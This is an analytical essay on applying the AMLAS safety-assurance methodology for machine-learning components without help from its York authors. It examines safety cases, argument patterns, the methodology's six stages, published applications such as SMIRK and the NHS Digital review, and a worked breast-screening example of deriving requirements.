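# Applying an AI assurance methodology without its authors' help

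## What an assurance methodology asks of its user

An assurance methodology is a published procedure for producing, or judging, evidence that a system is acceptably safe. A reviewer can compare conventional code with the detailed specification it was written from, but much of a machine-learning component's specification is implicit in its training data, so new methodologies were needed. One such methodology, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), comes from the University of York and has six stages, which are set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021).

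Anyone can download AMLAS and try it, and some who have done so are outsiders who had no part in writing it. One example is the team behind SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. An outsider may have help from the authors (assisted use) or only the published text (document-only use). How much an outsider can do with the text alone depends on what it contains and what the user must supply.

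### Safety cases

A user of AMLAS writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The user starts from one broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support directly.

*Safety Case Patterns* (Kelly and McDermid) gives a deliberately simplified example. The top claim, that a control system is safe, is supported by the claims that the developer has eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard and that the rigour of the software development matched the hazards involved. The hazard claim then splits into three: hazard 1 can no longer occur, hazard 2 has an annual probability below one in a million, and hazard 3 has an annual probability below one in a thousand. The evidence for these three claims is a fault tree analysis,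 which traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and a formal verification, a mathematical proof about the software. Records of the development process support the software claim.

Other parts of the case specify what the claims mean rather than supplying evidence. "Identified" hazards are the ones in a particular hazard analysis, which the case cites as context. A justification explains the one-in-a-million figure as the limit for catastrophic hazards. Many cases also contain assumptions, which are statements that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the typical example that the list of credible hazards is complete. If that assumption is false, the argument fails, however good the fault trees for the listed hazards are.

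Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way to draw such an argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Circles hold references to evidence, and parallelograms hold strategies, which are short descriptions of how a claim divides into sub-claims. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own shapes. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

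The benefit is that a reader can see which parts of the argument to question. In the control system example, the developer built the primary protection system to integrity level 4 and the secondary one to level 2 (an integrity level is a grade of development rigour). SCSC points out that a reviewer could reasonably ask whether anyone had shown that those levels fit the hazards. It also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

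### Argument patterns

Safety engineers reuse arguments, often by copying text from an old safety case into a new one. Kelly and McDermid saw several dangers in this, including that the new system's context may differ in a way that invalidates the argument, and that nobody can trace the copies if the original turns out to be faulty. They proposed argument patterns instead, which are safety-case templates with blanks that the user fills in for a particular system. They hoped that patterns would preserve company expertise and "tricks of the trade" that might otherwise go unrecorded.

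SCSC includes a pattern for arguing about software that could contribute to hazards in a larger system, and fills it in for an aircraft engine. Its main elements, slightly reworded, are as follows.

| Element | Pattern with blanks | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | {Software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z} | The fuel control software is acceptably safe to operate within the engine system |
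| One claim per hazard | The contribution of {software Y} to {hazard X} is under acceptable control | One claim for fuel starvation and one for fuel exhaustion |
| One claim per contribution | {Contribution W} to {hazard X} is under acceptable control | For starvation: management of fuel distribution, the fuel pump and the cut-off valve. For exhaustion: fuel monitoring and fuel jettison |
| Assumption | The list of system hazards is correct | The list of system hazards is correct |

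Most of this is clerical work once somebody knows the hazards and how the software contributes to them, but the pattern includes neither. SCSC's own table of fillings also has rows for brake control software, which list three hazards with "TBD" for the software's contribution to each. The "TBD" usefully shows that analysis is missing, but an engineer still has to do it. The word "acceptably" and the assumption, which contains no blanks, stay the same when the pattern is filled in, so a user could complete every field without thinking about either.

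For this reason a pattern is supposed to come with written documentation. SCSC lists twelve topics for it to cover, including when the pattern applies, what work remains after using it and which pitfalls other people have met. Kelly and McDermid warned that without such documentation there could be "ignorant and inappropriate use" of patterns on new projects. Their sample pattern, for arguing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, lists a pitfall that nobody could learn from the diagram: a team with no agreed stopping point may spend very different amounts of effort on risks of the same level.

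### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS combines argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence they need. Each stage has inputs and outputs, most of which are artefacts labelled by letter (documents, data sets, logs or test results), and ends with the user filling in that stage's pattern. This last step is mechanical enough to automate in part. On its page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York offers a prototype Microsoft Visio tool that builds the safety case as the user adds artefacts.

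Hawkins and colleagues expect the user to have a basic understanding of machine learning, safety engineering and autonomous systems. More importantly, the user must already have system safety requirements, including targets for acceptable risk, from a hazard analysis of the whole system. AMLAS does not cover that analysis. Its first argument pattern contains an explicit assumption that the analysis was done correctly, and the argument supporting that assumption belongs in the safety case for the wider system. If the analysis missed a critical hazard, a user can follow all six stages faithfully and still produce a worthless case.

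*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates every stage with the same invented example, a camera-based component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

**Scoping** takes the system safety requirements and descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component, and produces the safety requirements that fall on the component and an argument recording the scope. The user must decide how much responsibility for safety to give the component, since a backup sensor or an attentive human might take some of it. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles, then considering how many signs the car will meet, how many video frames it gets of each and how long it needs to brake. They conclude that the component must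 detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They give the factors behind these numbers but not the arithmetic, so a reader cannot check the result or copy the calculation.

**Requirements.** The user translates the component's requirements into ones that a machine-learning model can meet and a tester can measure. These must always cover performance and robustness, which means continuing to perform when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. The user also produces the stage's argument and a record of how they validated the requirements, usually through expert review or simulation. The hard decision is which metric to use and where to set the threshold. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a single score that combines finding objects with locating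 them accurately, and set the minimum at 0.90. The model must hold that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. They add that the user would have to show that a score of 0.90 ensures the three earlier requirements are met. They also list the definition of precise metrics as an open question, so a user who gets stuck here may not have misread the methodology.

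**Data.** The user writes data requirements based on the machine-learning requirements, along with a report justifying them. The methodology then requires three separate data sets (one for development, one for the developers' internal tests and one for later verification), a log of how the team generated them, the results of validating them and an argument. The user decides what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the car will drive in the UK but the images come from Germany, so someone has to find and remove the irrelevant signs. To be complete, the data must represent each "viable" combination of the six environmental features. Their stated levels give 1,728 combinations, and the user has to work out which are viable and how many images of each are enough.

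**Learning.** This stage takes the requirements, development data and internal test data, and produces a model, a development log, internal test results and an argument. The user chooses a type of model, then one model from the many that training produces. Several candidates may satisfy every requirement, with some missing more signs and others raising more false alarms, so somebody has to decide which error is worse for this car.

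**Verification.** The user tests the chosen model on data that its developers have never seen, or proves properties of it mathematically, and produces results, a log and an argument. Every machine-learning safety requirement needs at least one verification activity. The user decides how independent the testers should be and how difficult to make the tests. Paterson and colleagues add images that combine fog, low light and obscured signs, and describe finding the amount of simulated fog at which the score drops below 0.90, which in their illustration is 0.5 on the simulator's scale. The argument then depends on a judgement that normal driving will not involve fog thicker than 0.5. To make that judgement, the user needs to know what fog at 0.5 looks like on a road.

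**Deployment** comes last, when the model goes into the real system. In the 2021 guidance, the inputs are the model, the system-level descriptions and requirements, and a set of operational scenarios. The outputs are a log of predicted erroneous behaviour, integration test results and the deployment argument. The user chooses the scenarios and decides which assumptions the system should monitor during operation and what it should do when one fails. In the stop-sign example, the car's hardware needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower resolution, so the team has to rerun its verification tests on that hardware.

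These stages are not a single pass. A bad verification result may send the user back for more data or for different requirements.

Someone working only from the text should also check which version they have. The 2021 guidance has 17 activities, while Paterson and colleagues describe 18 and rearrange the last stage. Artefact DD is the log of erroneous behaviour in the first and a log of deployment assumptions in the second, and HH changes from the deployment argument to the integration test results. The 2021 version also contains slips. For example, under Activity 17, the deployment argument, Hawkins and colleagues repeat the inputs and output of Activity 14, so a user who followed the text literally would write the verification argument twice. The heading makes the intention clear enough for an attentive user, but someone with only the document has to notice such slips without help.

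### Three kinds of instruction

Hawkins and colleagues mark everything compulsory with the word "shall". Users can see from this what they may not skip, but they can't easily tell from it how much they have to work out for themselves, because "shall" covers very different kinds of instructions.

Some instructions specify an output. The user must produce three separate data sets, carry out at least one verification activity for each requirement and document the results. Two strangers reading the same project files would nearly always agree on whether the team had done these things.

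Others name an output but leave its content open. The user must justify that the data requirements are "sufficient", specify how relevant the data must be, and report internal tests with measures that are "appropriate" for the requirements. SCSC lists "appropriate" among words it calls essentially meaningless unless the writer defines them in verifiable terms. "Sufficient" is not on the list, but it has the same problem. A user can write a document with the right title and letter without knowing whether it is good enough.

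The notes and examples in the guidance help with this. In one example, 93.6% of the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure came from male patients. Hawkins and colleagues use it to show what a requirement for balanced data should have caught. A hospital team would learn a lot from this example, but a team building a warehouse robot would learn only that balance matters and would still have to work out which features of its data need balancing. The guidance describes its examples as non-exhaustive and says that later case studies will provide fuller ones.

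The remaining instructions call for expert judgement. From them the user mostly learns whom to ask, and gets no method for reaching the answer. Hawkins and colleagues allow the choice of model type to rest on expert knowledge and previous experience. They want the people who collect verification data to adopt a "different mindset" and look for realistic ways the model might fail. They suggest stakeholders' opinions, which may rest on personal experience, as one source for the criteria of acceptable risk.

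Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but that is missing from the written procedure. For example, a tester might be able to tell that a set of foggy images is too easy but be unable to write down the rule for telling.

These kinds of instruction overlap. For instance, the verification log is a fixed output, but it has to show that verification was "sufficiently independent" of development, and the advice is to make independence proportionate to how critical the model is. The user has to judge whether that means a separate data set, team or organisation. A reviewer who only checks that the log exists will miss most of what could be wrong with it.

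### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models publish a different sort of document, called a frontier safety framework. In its basic form, it requires the developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, the point at which some ability would pose severe risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluation group METR, covers twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* permitted deployment if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had implemented the next grade of safeguards and completed a follow-up assessment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research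 organisation GovAI, the original version also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

A safety case, unlike a framework, is an argument that one system is safe in one environment, working down from that claim to the evidence for it. A framework is a set of rules written in advance for models that may not exist yet, and the rules are triggered by what a model can do rather than what a particular customer will use it for. Somebody checking a model against these rules can establish that it crossed a threshold and that the promised safeguard exists, but showing that the safeguard makes the model safe enough takes a separate argument. Anthropic has since moved some way towards providing one. It substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the April version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section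 on risk reports, in which the company argues in writing about how much risk its current models pose, with provisions for external review.

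## Finding out how much help the documented users had

A published application of AMLAS shows how well the text works on its own only if the team had no other guidance. If an AMLAS author helps a team decide what counts as "sufficient" data, the safety case may depend more on that author's advice than on the document. Papers about AMLAS mostly describe the system and its safety case, so readers have to use author lists, funding notes and, for SMIRK, one sentence about threats to validity to infer how much help the team had.

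A three-position scale is enough to sort the published uses by how much help the methodology's authors gave. In "authors on the team", at least one person who wrote the methodology also worked on the application. In "authors advising", they stayed off the team but gave a workshop, answered questions or commented on drafts. Both are assisted use. In "document-only use", the team had no contact with the authors. For AMLAS, the authors are Hawkins and colleagues, the six York researchers who wrote the 2021 guidance.

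The scale measures only contact with the authors. A document-only team might include people with decades of experience in safety engineering, and on a team that includes an author, that author might be the only member who had ever written a safety case.

| System | Team | AMLAS authors' role | What the team published | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite wildfire detector | University of York and Craft Prospect, a Glasgow company | Two of the four co-authors | Journal paper presenting the safety case, plus practical guidance | Authors on the team |
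| AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis | Mainly Imperial College London and York | Two of the six co-authors | Journal paper on four hazardous scenarios and a retrained model | Authors on the team |
| NHS Digital review of AMLAS | NHS Digital, York and two manufacturers | One of the six co-authors | Review and its list of questions, but no safety case | Authors on the team |
| SMIRK, pedestrian emergency braking | RISE, Lund University and four Swedish companies | Gave a workshop | Complete safety case, code and data | Authors advising |
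| safe.trAIn, obstacle detection for a driverless train | Siemens and partners | Not mentioned | Conference paper on the project's own process and argument | Unclear |
| Naval electro-optic (camera-type) systems | Thales UK | Not mentioned | Four-point abstract of a talk | Unclear |

None of the six is clearly document-only.

### Applications with York authors on the team

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies all six AMLAS stages to a component designed to spot fires from orbit. Richard Hawkins and Chiara Picardi are AMLAS authors, and their two co-authors work at Craft Prospect. The paper is therefore a good guide to what the AMLAS authors meant by their instructions, but it can't show what Craft Prospect would have done with only the downloaded guidance.

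The company's own account also suggests that it had help. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's AMLAS page, Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect credits "working with AAIP and using AMLAS" for the company's understanding of the process (AAIP is the York programme that developed AMLAS). Ireland adds that the company now uses AMLAS in its work on other space technologies. Even if those later projects involved no contact with York, the company would still be drawing on what it learned from the authors the first time.

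Some of that learning was written down. The ACTIONS demonstrator project's *Practical guidance*, which York published, describes how the wildfire project followed AMLAS, both for the fire detector and for a second component that maps burnt land. A later team working only from documents can therefore use some of what an assisted project learned.

The work on the AI Clinician is a less complete application of AMLAS. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) say they applied "the principles of" AMLAS to it. They defined four hazardous scenarios, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure. They then used hospital records to compare how often the model and human clinicians made those choices. They also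 retrained the model with penalties for making them.

Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, two of the co-authors, also wrote AMLAS. Their involvement probably mattered more here than on most projects. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, whereas Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Somebody had to decide which AMLAS instructions still applied and how to replace the others. An outsider working from the text would have had much less information for making those decisions.

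In the NHS Digital review, *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked two manufacturers how AMLAS compared with what they already did, but did not really apply it. They held three one-hour online workshops with each manufacturer and went through AMLAS stage by stage. One manufacturer makes software that helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other makes software that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. The researchers concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare but needs supplementary guidance.

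Habli is also a co-author of this review. Shakir Laher, the lead author, is affiliated with both NHS Digital and York, and York's programme funded the work. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the review reports several gaps, but the form of the questions may have encouraged agreement. In the published sample, the researchers quote an AMLAS instruction about verification and ask whether the manufacturer agrees that it is "a sensible approach". It is easy to say yes to that, particularly when someone who helped produce the instruction is on the research team. Following the instruction on a real product would have tested it better.

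### SMIRK and its workshop

SMIRK comes closest to a test of the methodology's text by outsiders. The system brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian on a rural road, using radar to detect an object and a camera-based model to determine whether it is a person. SMIRK exists only in a commercial driving simulator, and its makers stress that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, the system described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), in a two-year project because researchers had no open automotive system with a complete safety case to study. The partners were RISE (a Swedish research institute), Lund University and the companies Semcon, Infotiv, QRTECH and Combitech. Some of these partners had worked together since 2016.

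The team started with a prototype, then brought in AMLAS alongside SOTIF, an automotive standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It used SOTIF and a hazard workshop with all the partners to produce the system safety requirements that AMLAS takes as given. The partners also formally inspected the two main specifications before the main testing began. They produced all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes and published the code, the full safety argument and 185 gigabytes of images.

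Borg and colleagues describe the result as the "first complete application of AMLAS independent from its authors". Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the work "does not involve any of the inventors of the framework". But in their discussion of validity, they report that they "invited the developers to give a workshop with plenty of interactivity" to support a valid implementation.

This makes SMIRK an assisted use. The stronger wording can't be literally true, because the people who gave the team an interactive workshop were involved to some extent. More importantly, SMIRK is no longer evidence that a competent team can get from the download to a complete safety case without asking anyone. If the team had misread an instruction, the workshop was the obvious place for somebody from York to notice.

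Much of the claim still holds, though. None of the paper's ten authors wrote AMLAS. The Swedish team chose the metrics, generated the data, trained and tested the model and wrote the argument, and one workshop could not have settled every choice in a two-year project. The team also had no methodology of its own to defend. SMIRK is good evidence that people who did not write AMLAS can apply it from start to finish if they have some help.

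How much the workshop mattered is unclear. Borg and colleagues describe it in a single sentence, without giving its date, the questions they asked or anything they changed afterwards. It might have been little more than a lecture on the published text if it was held before the work began, but it could have resolved the project's hardest problems if it was held halfway through, with a draft safety case to discuss.

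York also influenced SMIRK through published work. The team took most of its requirements, with some adaptation, from a 2020 paper on detecting pedestrians at crossings, partly so that other researchers could compare the two systems. Hawkins and Picardi are among its authors. SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Anyone could have borrowed this material, so it doesn't count as contact with the authors. But it makes SMIRK an easier case than most, because few teams will find a York paper that already contains nearly the right requirements.

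The team also had other personal help. SMIRK considers braking when a collision is less than four seconds away. That figure came from an earlier research system, and the team confirmed it during a research stay in Luxembourg. Staff at the simulator's maker supplied technical details. A document-only user of AMLAS could have had all of this help.

Despite its openness, the paper contains little about AMLAS's wording. Most of the lessons that Borg and colleagues report concern machine-learning engineering, such as how confusing newcomers find the metrics for object detection. Their main conclusion about AMLAS itself is that it combines well with SOTIF. They may have had little trouble with the text, or the workshop may have resolved any problems before anyone wrote them down.

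In their 2025 journal paper, Paterson and colleagues at York cite SMIRK as outside evidence. They write that they are encouraged by "independent studies" such as this one, which they credit with producing "impartial evidence" of the benefits and limitations of AMLAS. They do not mention the workshop in that passage. "Impartial" seems fair, since the Swedish team had no obvious reason to flatter AMLAS, but "independent" could easily mislead readers into thinking that the team worked without help.

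Paterson and colleagues are more cautious about the overall record. They say the public studies give "some evidence" that AMLAS can be applied in various sectors, and that they are running more case studies to find out how feasible and effective it is.

### Uses with no stated contact

The two industrial users at the bottom of the table might have worked from the document alone, but neither case would be a straightforward test of the text. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), both of Siemens, report on safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German project. The machine-learning part of the project's development process draws on AMLAS and an international standard. For the safety argument, however, the project used its own list of AI-specific concerns, such as inaccurate data labels, and tried to show that it had dealt with each one. Zeller and Schnitzer consider AMLAS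 generic because it makes no assumptions about the particular weaknesses of AI.

safe.trAIn used AMLAS as a source for its own process. That may well be common among companies, and sensible given that railways have their own approval rules. But it makes the project weak evidence on whether outsiders can follow the AMLAS instructions. If the project's process omits an AMLAS step, the engineers may have misunderstood the step, or they may have understood it and chosen something they thought was better.

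There is even less information about the naval work. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) is the conference listing for a talk that Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, was due to give in April 2026. The abstract says the work aligns naval assurance with AMLAS, which could mean anything from carrying out every AMLAS activity to using only the names of its stages. It also says the work tightens the requirements as humans supervise the system less closely, and applies SOTIF and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled).

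Student work may also include document-only use, since students can download AMLAS too. *The adoption of SACM to support the safety assurance of AV*, a thesis at Telkom University in Indonesia, covers AMLAS-based assurance cases for a self-driving vehicle's object-recognition software. It would be a candidate if its author had no contact with York. It mainly compares two ways of representing such a case, GSN and SACM (the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel), so it may be more informative about notation than about how to carry out the six stages.

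Other research on driving systems mentions more applications but doesn't clarify how much help the users had. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions applications of AMLAS and similar methods to three systems: the trajectory-prediction component of Baidu's Apollo driving software, the reinforcement-learning components of Quanser autonomous vehicles, and SMIRK. It groups the methods together, so a reader can't assume that each system used AMLAS.

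*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. It uses a delivery vehicle as a running example, and a demonstrator on a physical robot is planned for later. The adaptation is useful to anyone with a system like the AI Clinician, but its writers were changing the instructions, so it can't show whether an outsider would have understood the original ones.

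*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a separate approach to writing assurance cases. Its review of earlier methods criticises AMLAS as "largely conceptual" and dependent on manual work. The criticism could be right, but it carries less weight than the same complaint from a team that had spent a year trying to produce the artefacts.

### The attempts that nobody published

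Hawkins and colleagues report in a footnote to the wildfire paper that people had downloaded the AMLAS guidance more than 1,000 times by 2023. Only a handful of applications have appeared in print. Many of those people probably wanted to read the guidance, teach from it or borrow an idea, so the difference doesn't measure failed attempts. But some presumably tried to apply it, and a few of those must have given up.

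The few teams that get stuck and give up could say the most about where the text falls short, but they have little reason to write about it. A team that gets stuck on its safety requirements has no safety case to show a journal, and its managers would rather it spent the time on something else. Novelty also helps research get published, and a team that gave up can't claim the kind of novelty that published papers have claimed. Borg and colleagues claimed the first complete independent application. A year later, the wildfire paper claimed to be the first detailed, structured safety case for any machine-learning component.

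York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy states that industries across the globe have used AMLAS and links to three papers as examples: the wildfire detector, SMIRK and the AI Clinician. Here too, all three teams had help from AMLAS authors. The Centre has good reason to choose its best-developed examples, and it would naturally know most about the projects it worked with, but an outsider who starts from these examples will see only assisted uses.

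The missing attempts probably make AMLAS look easier to apply than it is, so a difficulty reported by one of these teams deserves more weight than a stage that went smoothly. If a team that could question the authors still struggled with an instruction, a team with only the document would probably struggle too. A team that had no trouble may have been helped by clear instructions, the authors or its own experience.

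The record also contains few products in everyday use. SMIRK runs in a simulator, and Craft Prospect first applied AMLAS to a simulated mission. Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on past patients' records and describe its first version as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is. One exception is a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that, according to Paterson and colleagues, is in both clinical trials and clinical use. A manufacturer has to defend its thresholds to a regulator, and perhaps later to a court, whereas a research team can settle for thresholds that make an interesting demonstration.

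Fear of legal action affected even SMIRK, a braking system that no car will ever carry. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners "highly reluctant to put their names anywhere" that might suggest liability, and warn that legal discussions can bring a research project to a complete halt. A company with a product on the road would have much more to lose by publishing a safety case, especially one with an admitted gap.

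The manufacturers in the NHS Digital review were careful too. Laher and colleagues refer to them only as A and B, and state that any gap they found does not mean a manufacturer was failing to meet its regulatory obligations. Manufacturer A limited its answer about trade-offs between candidate models to protect its intellectual property. Choosing between candidates is one of the decisions AMLAS leaves to the user, so an example from a real product would have been especially useful there.

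SMIRK's partners eventually agreed to go ahead with disclaimers added and most links between individual partners and their contributions removed. Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise weakens the validity of their work. It also means readers can't tell which partner wrote a particular requirement, or whether the people who wrote it had been at the workshop.

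## Setting the scope and deriving safety requirements

The first two stages of AMLAS start with a harm that the whole system could cause and derive a number that a team can test a model against. If the number doesn't follow from the harm, the team can complete every later stage correctly and still collect evidence about the wrong thing.

Hawkins and colleagues break the connection into steps. The user's hazard analysis has to identify how wrong outputs from the component could contribute to a hazard, and it yields the system safety requirements. The user works out from these what the component must do (artefact E). This requirement should not mention any machine-learning technology or metric, because the system needs the same thing from the component whatever is inside it. The user writes the requirements on the model (artefact H) only after that. This last translation is necessary because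 testers can't measure risk directly on a model, only things like how often its answers are right. Finally, the user validates the translation (artefact J).

### One chain for a breast-screening reader

Hawkins and colleagues mention cancer screening in several short, separate examples. This section joins them, with some invented figures, into one connected example of a model that acts as the second of two readers of each mammogram. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer. The first human reader catches 68 of the cancers and misses 12. The second human reader catches 6 of those 12. The service recalls every woman whom either reader flags, so it misses 6 cancers.

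1. **Hazard.** The service sends home a woman who has cancer.
2. **System safety requirement.** With the model as second reader, the service shall miss no more than 6 cancers per 10,000 women. Hawkins and colleagues list comparison with an existing system as one source of criteria for acceptable risk.
3. **Requirement on the component.** The second reader shall catch at least half of the cancers that the first reader misses. A human could meet this too. It also depends on how the service works. If the first reader could see the model's answer before deciding, they might rely on it and miss more than 12, and the requirement would have to be stricter.
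4. **Requirements on the model.** On images from the types of X-ray machine that the service uses, the model shall flag at least 50% of the cancers that the first reader missed. A second requirement limits how many healthy women it may flag, because unnecessary recalls lead to unnecessary biopsies.

A company might skip the middle steps and require high sensitivity, the share of all cancers that a reader catches. Here is how two imaginary models would compare with the human they replace.

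| Second reader | Sensitivity | Catches, of the 12 that the first reader missed | Cancers the service misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85% | 6 | 6 |
| Model P | 90% | 4 | 8 |
| Model Q | 85% | 8 | 4 |

A company that looked only at sensitivity would choose Model P, which has the highest sensitivity but makes the service worse because it mostly catches cancers that the first reader had already caught. Model Q is no more sensitive than the human but cuts missed cancers by a third.

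To test the requirement, the company needs mammograms of cancers that a human reader missed. At 12 such cancers per 10,000 women, finding 300 would take the records of 250,000 women. A company that had simply required 90% sensitivity might never find out that it needed these mammograms.

The last translation can go wrong even in York's own worked example. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues replace the 1.2-metre limit on position errors with a minimum mean average precision, a score that depends partly on how much the model's box overlaps the true box in the image. To justify the switch, they propose to show that any overlap bad enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A safety case needs to show the converse, that any box that breaks the limit also fails the score. Otherwise, a box that is too far out could pass. An outsider could therefore follow the method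 faithfully and still end up with a model that misplaces signs.

### What the NHS Digital review found

Laher and colleagues approached only manufacturers that had deployed their products or were ready to. Laher wrote questions on each of the six stages, quoting the AMLAS text where possible. The two companies answered in their three one-hour workshops, which allowed about half an hour of discussion per stage. If they needed to ask colleagues, they answered afterwards. The researchers then sorted the answers for each stage by whether they agreed with AMLAS, diverged from it, or showed gaps in it. They did not formally code the answers because there were so few companies.

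On scoping, both manufacturers accepted that a safety assessment of the whole system should come first. Manufacturer A, whose software acts as a second reader of mammograms, said its risk assessments, clinical workflow plans and existing standards already covered part of what AMLAS requires. Manufacturer B, whose software identifies patients likely to need unplanned care, had considered how the software's decisions affected the wider clinical pathway. Both were confident they could produce the scoping stage's outputs.

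When the researchers asked how the two companies scoped safety in practice, however, the conversation moved to performance metrics. Both mostly judged safety by those metrics, and took an acceptable score to show that the model's contribution to the wider system was safe.

The answers on requirements were similar. Manufacturer A tracked recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women the software correctly clears) at each site. Manufacturer B wanted no missed patients in connection with extreme events such as death, and an AUC above 0.80. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random patient who will need unplanned care higher than a random patient who won't. Neither company explicitly derived safety requirements for the component from those for the system, and then requirements for the model from those for the component.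 The link was only implied, in that a missed case could harm a patient.

These are sensible things to measure, but they leave safety questions open. Manufacturer B's staff coach the patients whom the software identifies, so a patient it misses gets no coaching. An AUC of 0.80 doesn't determine how many patients the software will miss, because that number depends on the score at which the company starts offering coaching. Manufacturer A did not run its software on images that the software could not read. That is reasonable, but a requirement on the whole service would also have to cover who reads those images.

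AMLAS prescribes safety requirements for data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but neither company set these. Both used real records from partner healthcare organisations, which match the intended population fairly well but leave out people who never attend. Laher and colleagues think the companies mainly need to change their mindset here, and that this will not be simple. They also could not decide which of the four properties should cover drift, where the patients a model is used on gradually diverge from those in its training data.

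The review counts the way the companies split their data as agreement with AMLAS, which seems generous because AMLAS requires three separate sets. Manufacturer A described two sets, one for development and one for evaluation. Manufacturer B trained on 75% of its data and held out 25%. Either company may have divided its development data further without mentioning it, but a reader who used the review as a guide to AMLAS could conclude that two sets are enough.

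On **learning**, both companies discussed trade-offs between candidate models and repeatedly tested the models against their metrics. Manufacturer A found it hard to separate performance from safety: "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer". It added that system safety involved more than metrics, and that its deployment methods and workflows covered the rest. Manufacturer B worried that engineers would see safety as extra work. It suggested that a project owner map out the process and that the engineers mark the stages that most affect performance, so they would only have to log changes to those stages. It also wanted teams to record the practical effects of their choice of metric. For example, a model tuned to miss fewer patients will usually raise more false alarms.

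Neither company had explicitly derived the model's safety requirements from the system, but this omission is hard to see by the verification stage. AMLAS requires a verification activity for every safety requirement on the model, yet Laher and colleagues report no divergence at that stage. Both companies had metrics and test results, which look much the same whether or not anyone derived the targets from a hazard.

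The review covered existing practice, so it can't show that either company would have misread AMLAS when applying it to a product. Two companies are also too few to say how common the habit is. According to a University of York profile of Laher, the workshops used a draft of the guidance, and Laher had earlier studied under Habli, the AMLAS author who worked on the review. Three of the other co-authors worked for health technology companies, so some of the people who described company practice may also have helped write up the findings.

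Still, the finding is probably worth taking seriously, because everyone involved had some reason to report a good fit and they still reported this gap at three of the six stages (scoping, requirements and learning). An outsider could also easily carry the habit into a real application. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the requirements must not be "just generic performance measures", but their cancer-screening example describes them as true positive and false positive rates that take account of human performance and oversight. A company that already tracks sensitivity and specificity could read that and believe it had finished.

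Paterson and colleagues blame machine-learning practice in general, which they think gives too little attention to safety as a property of the whole system. They note that people in healthcare rarely define where a system, a service or a clinical pathway ends. That is a fair point, but it means many users will lack the input AMLAS needs.

### Teams that started from hazards

The step is hard even when a team starts from hazards. Festor and colleagues, who worked on the AI Clinician, struggled to define an unsafe treatment for sepsis, although their team included two AMLAS authors. Experts disagree on the right treatment, and the team had no good simulator for exploring the limits without endangering patients. It defined four hazardous scenarios from the literature and from clinicians' opinions, refined over several rounds. Each scenario represents too much or too little of one or both of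 the drugs that the system recommends.

One scenario is giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. When the team defined "low" as a mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg, the hospital records showed clinicians doing this at 15,630 of 29,089 data points, or 54%. Either clinicians were endangering patients more than half the time, or the definition also covers acceptable decisions. The team's analysis at least partly supports the second explanation. Clinicians did this more often with less severely ill patients, and may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Some patients near the end of life had probably also stayed in the data, despite attempts to exclude them.

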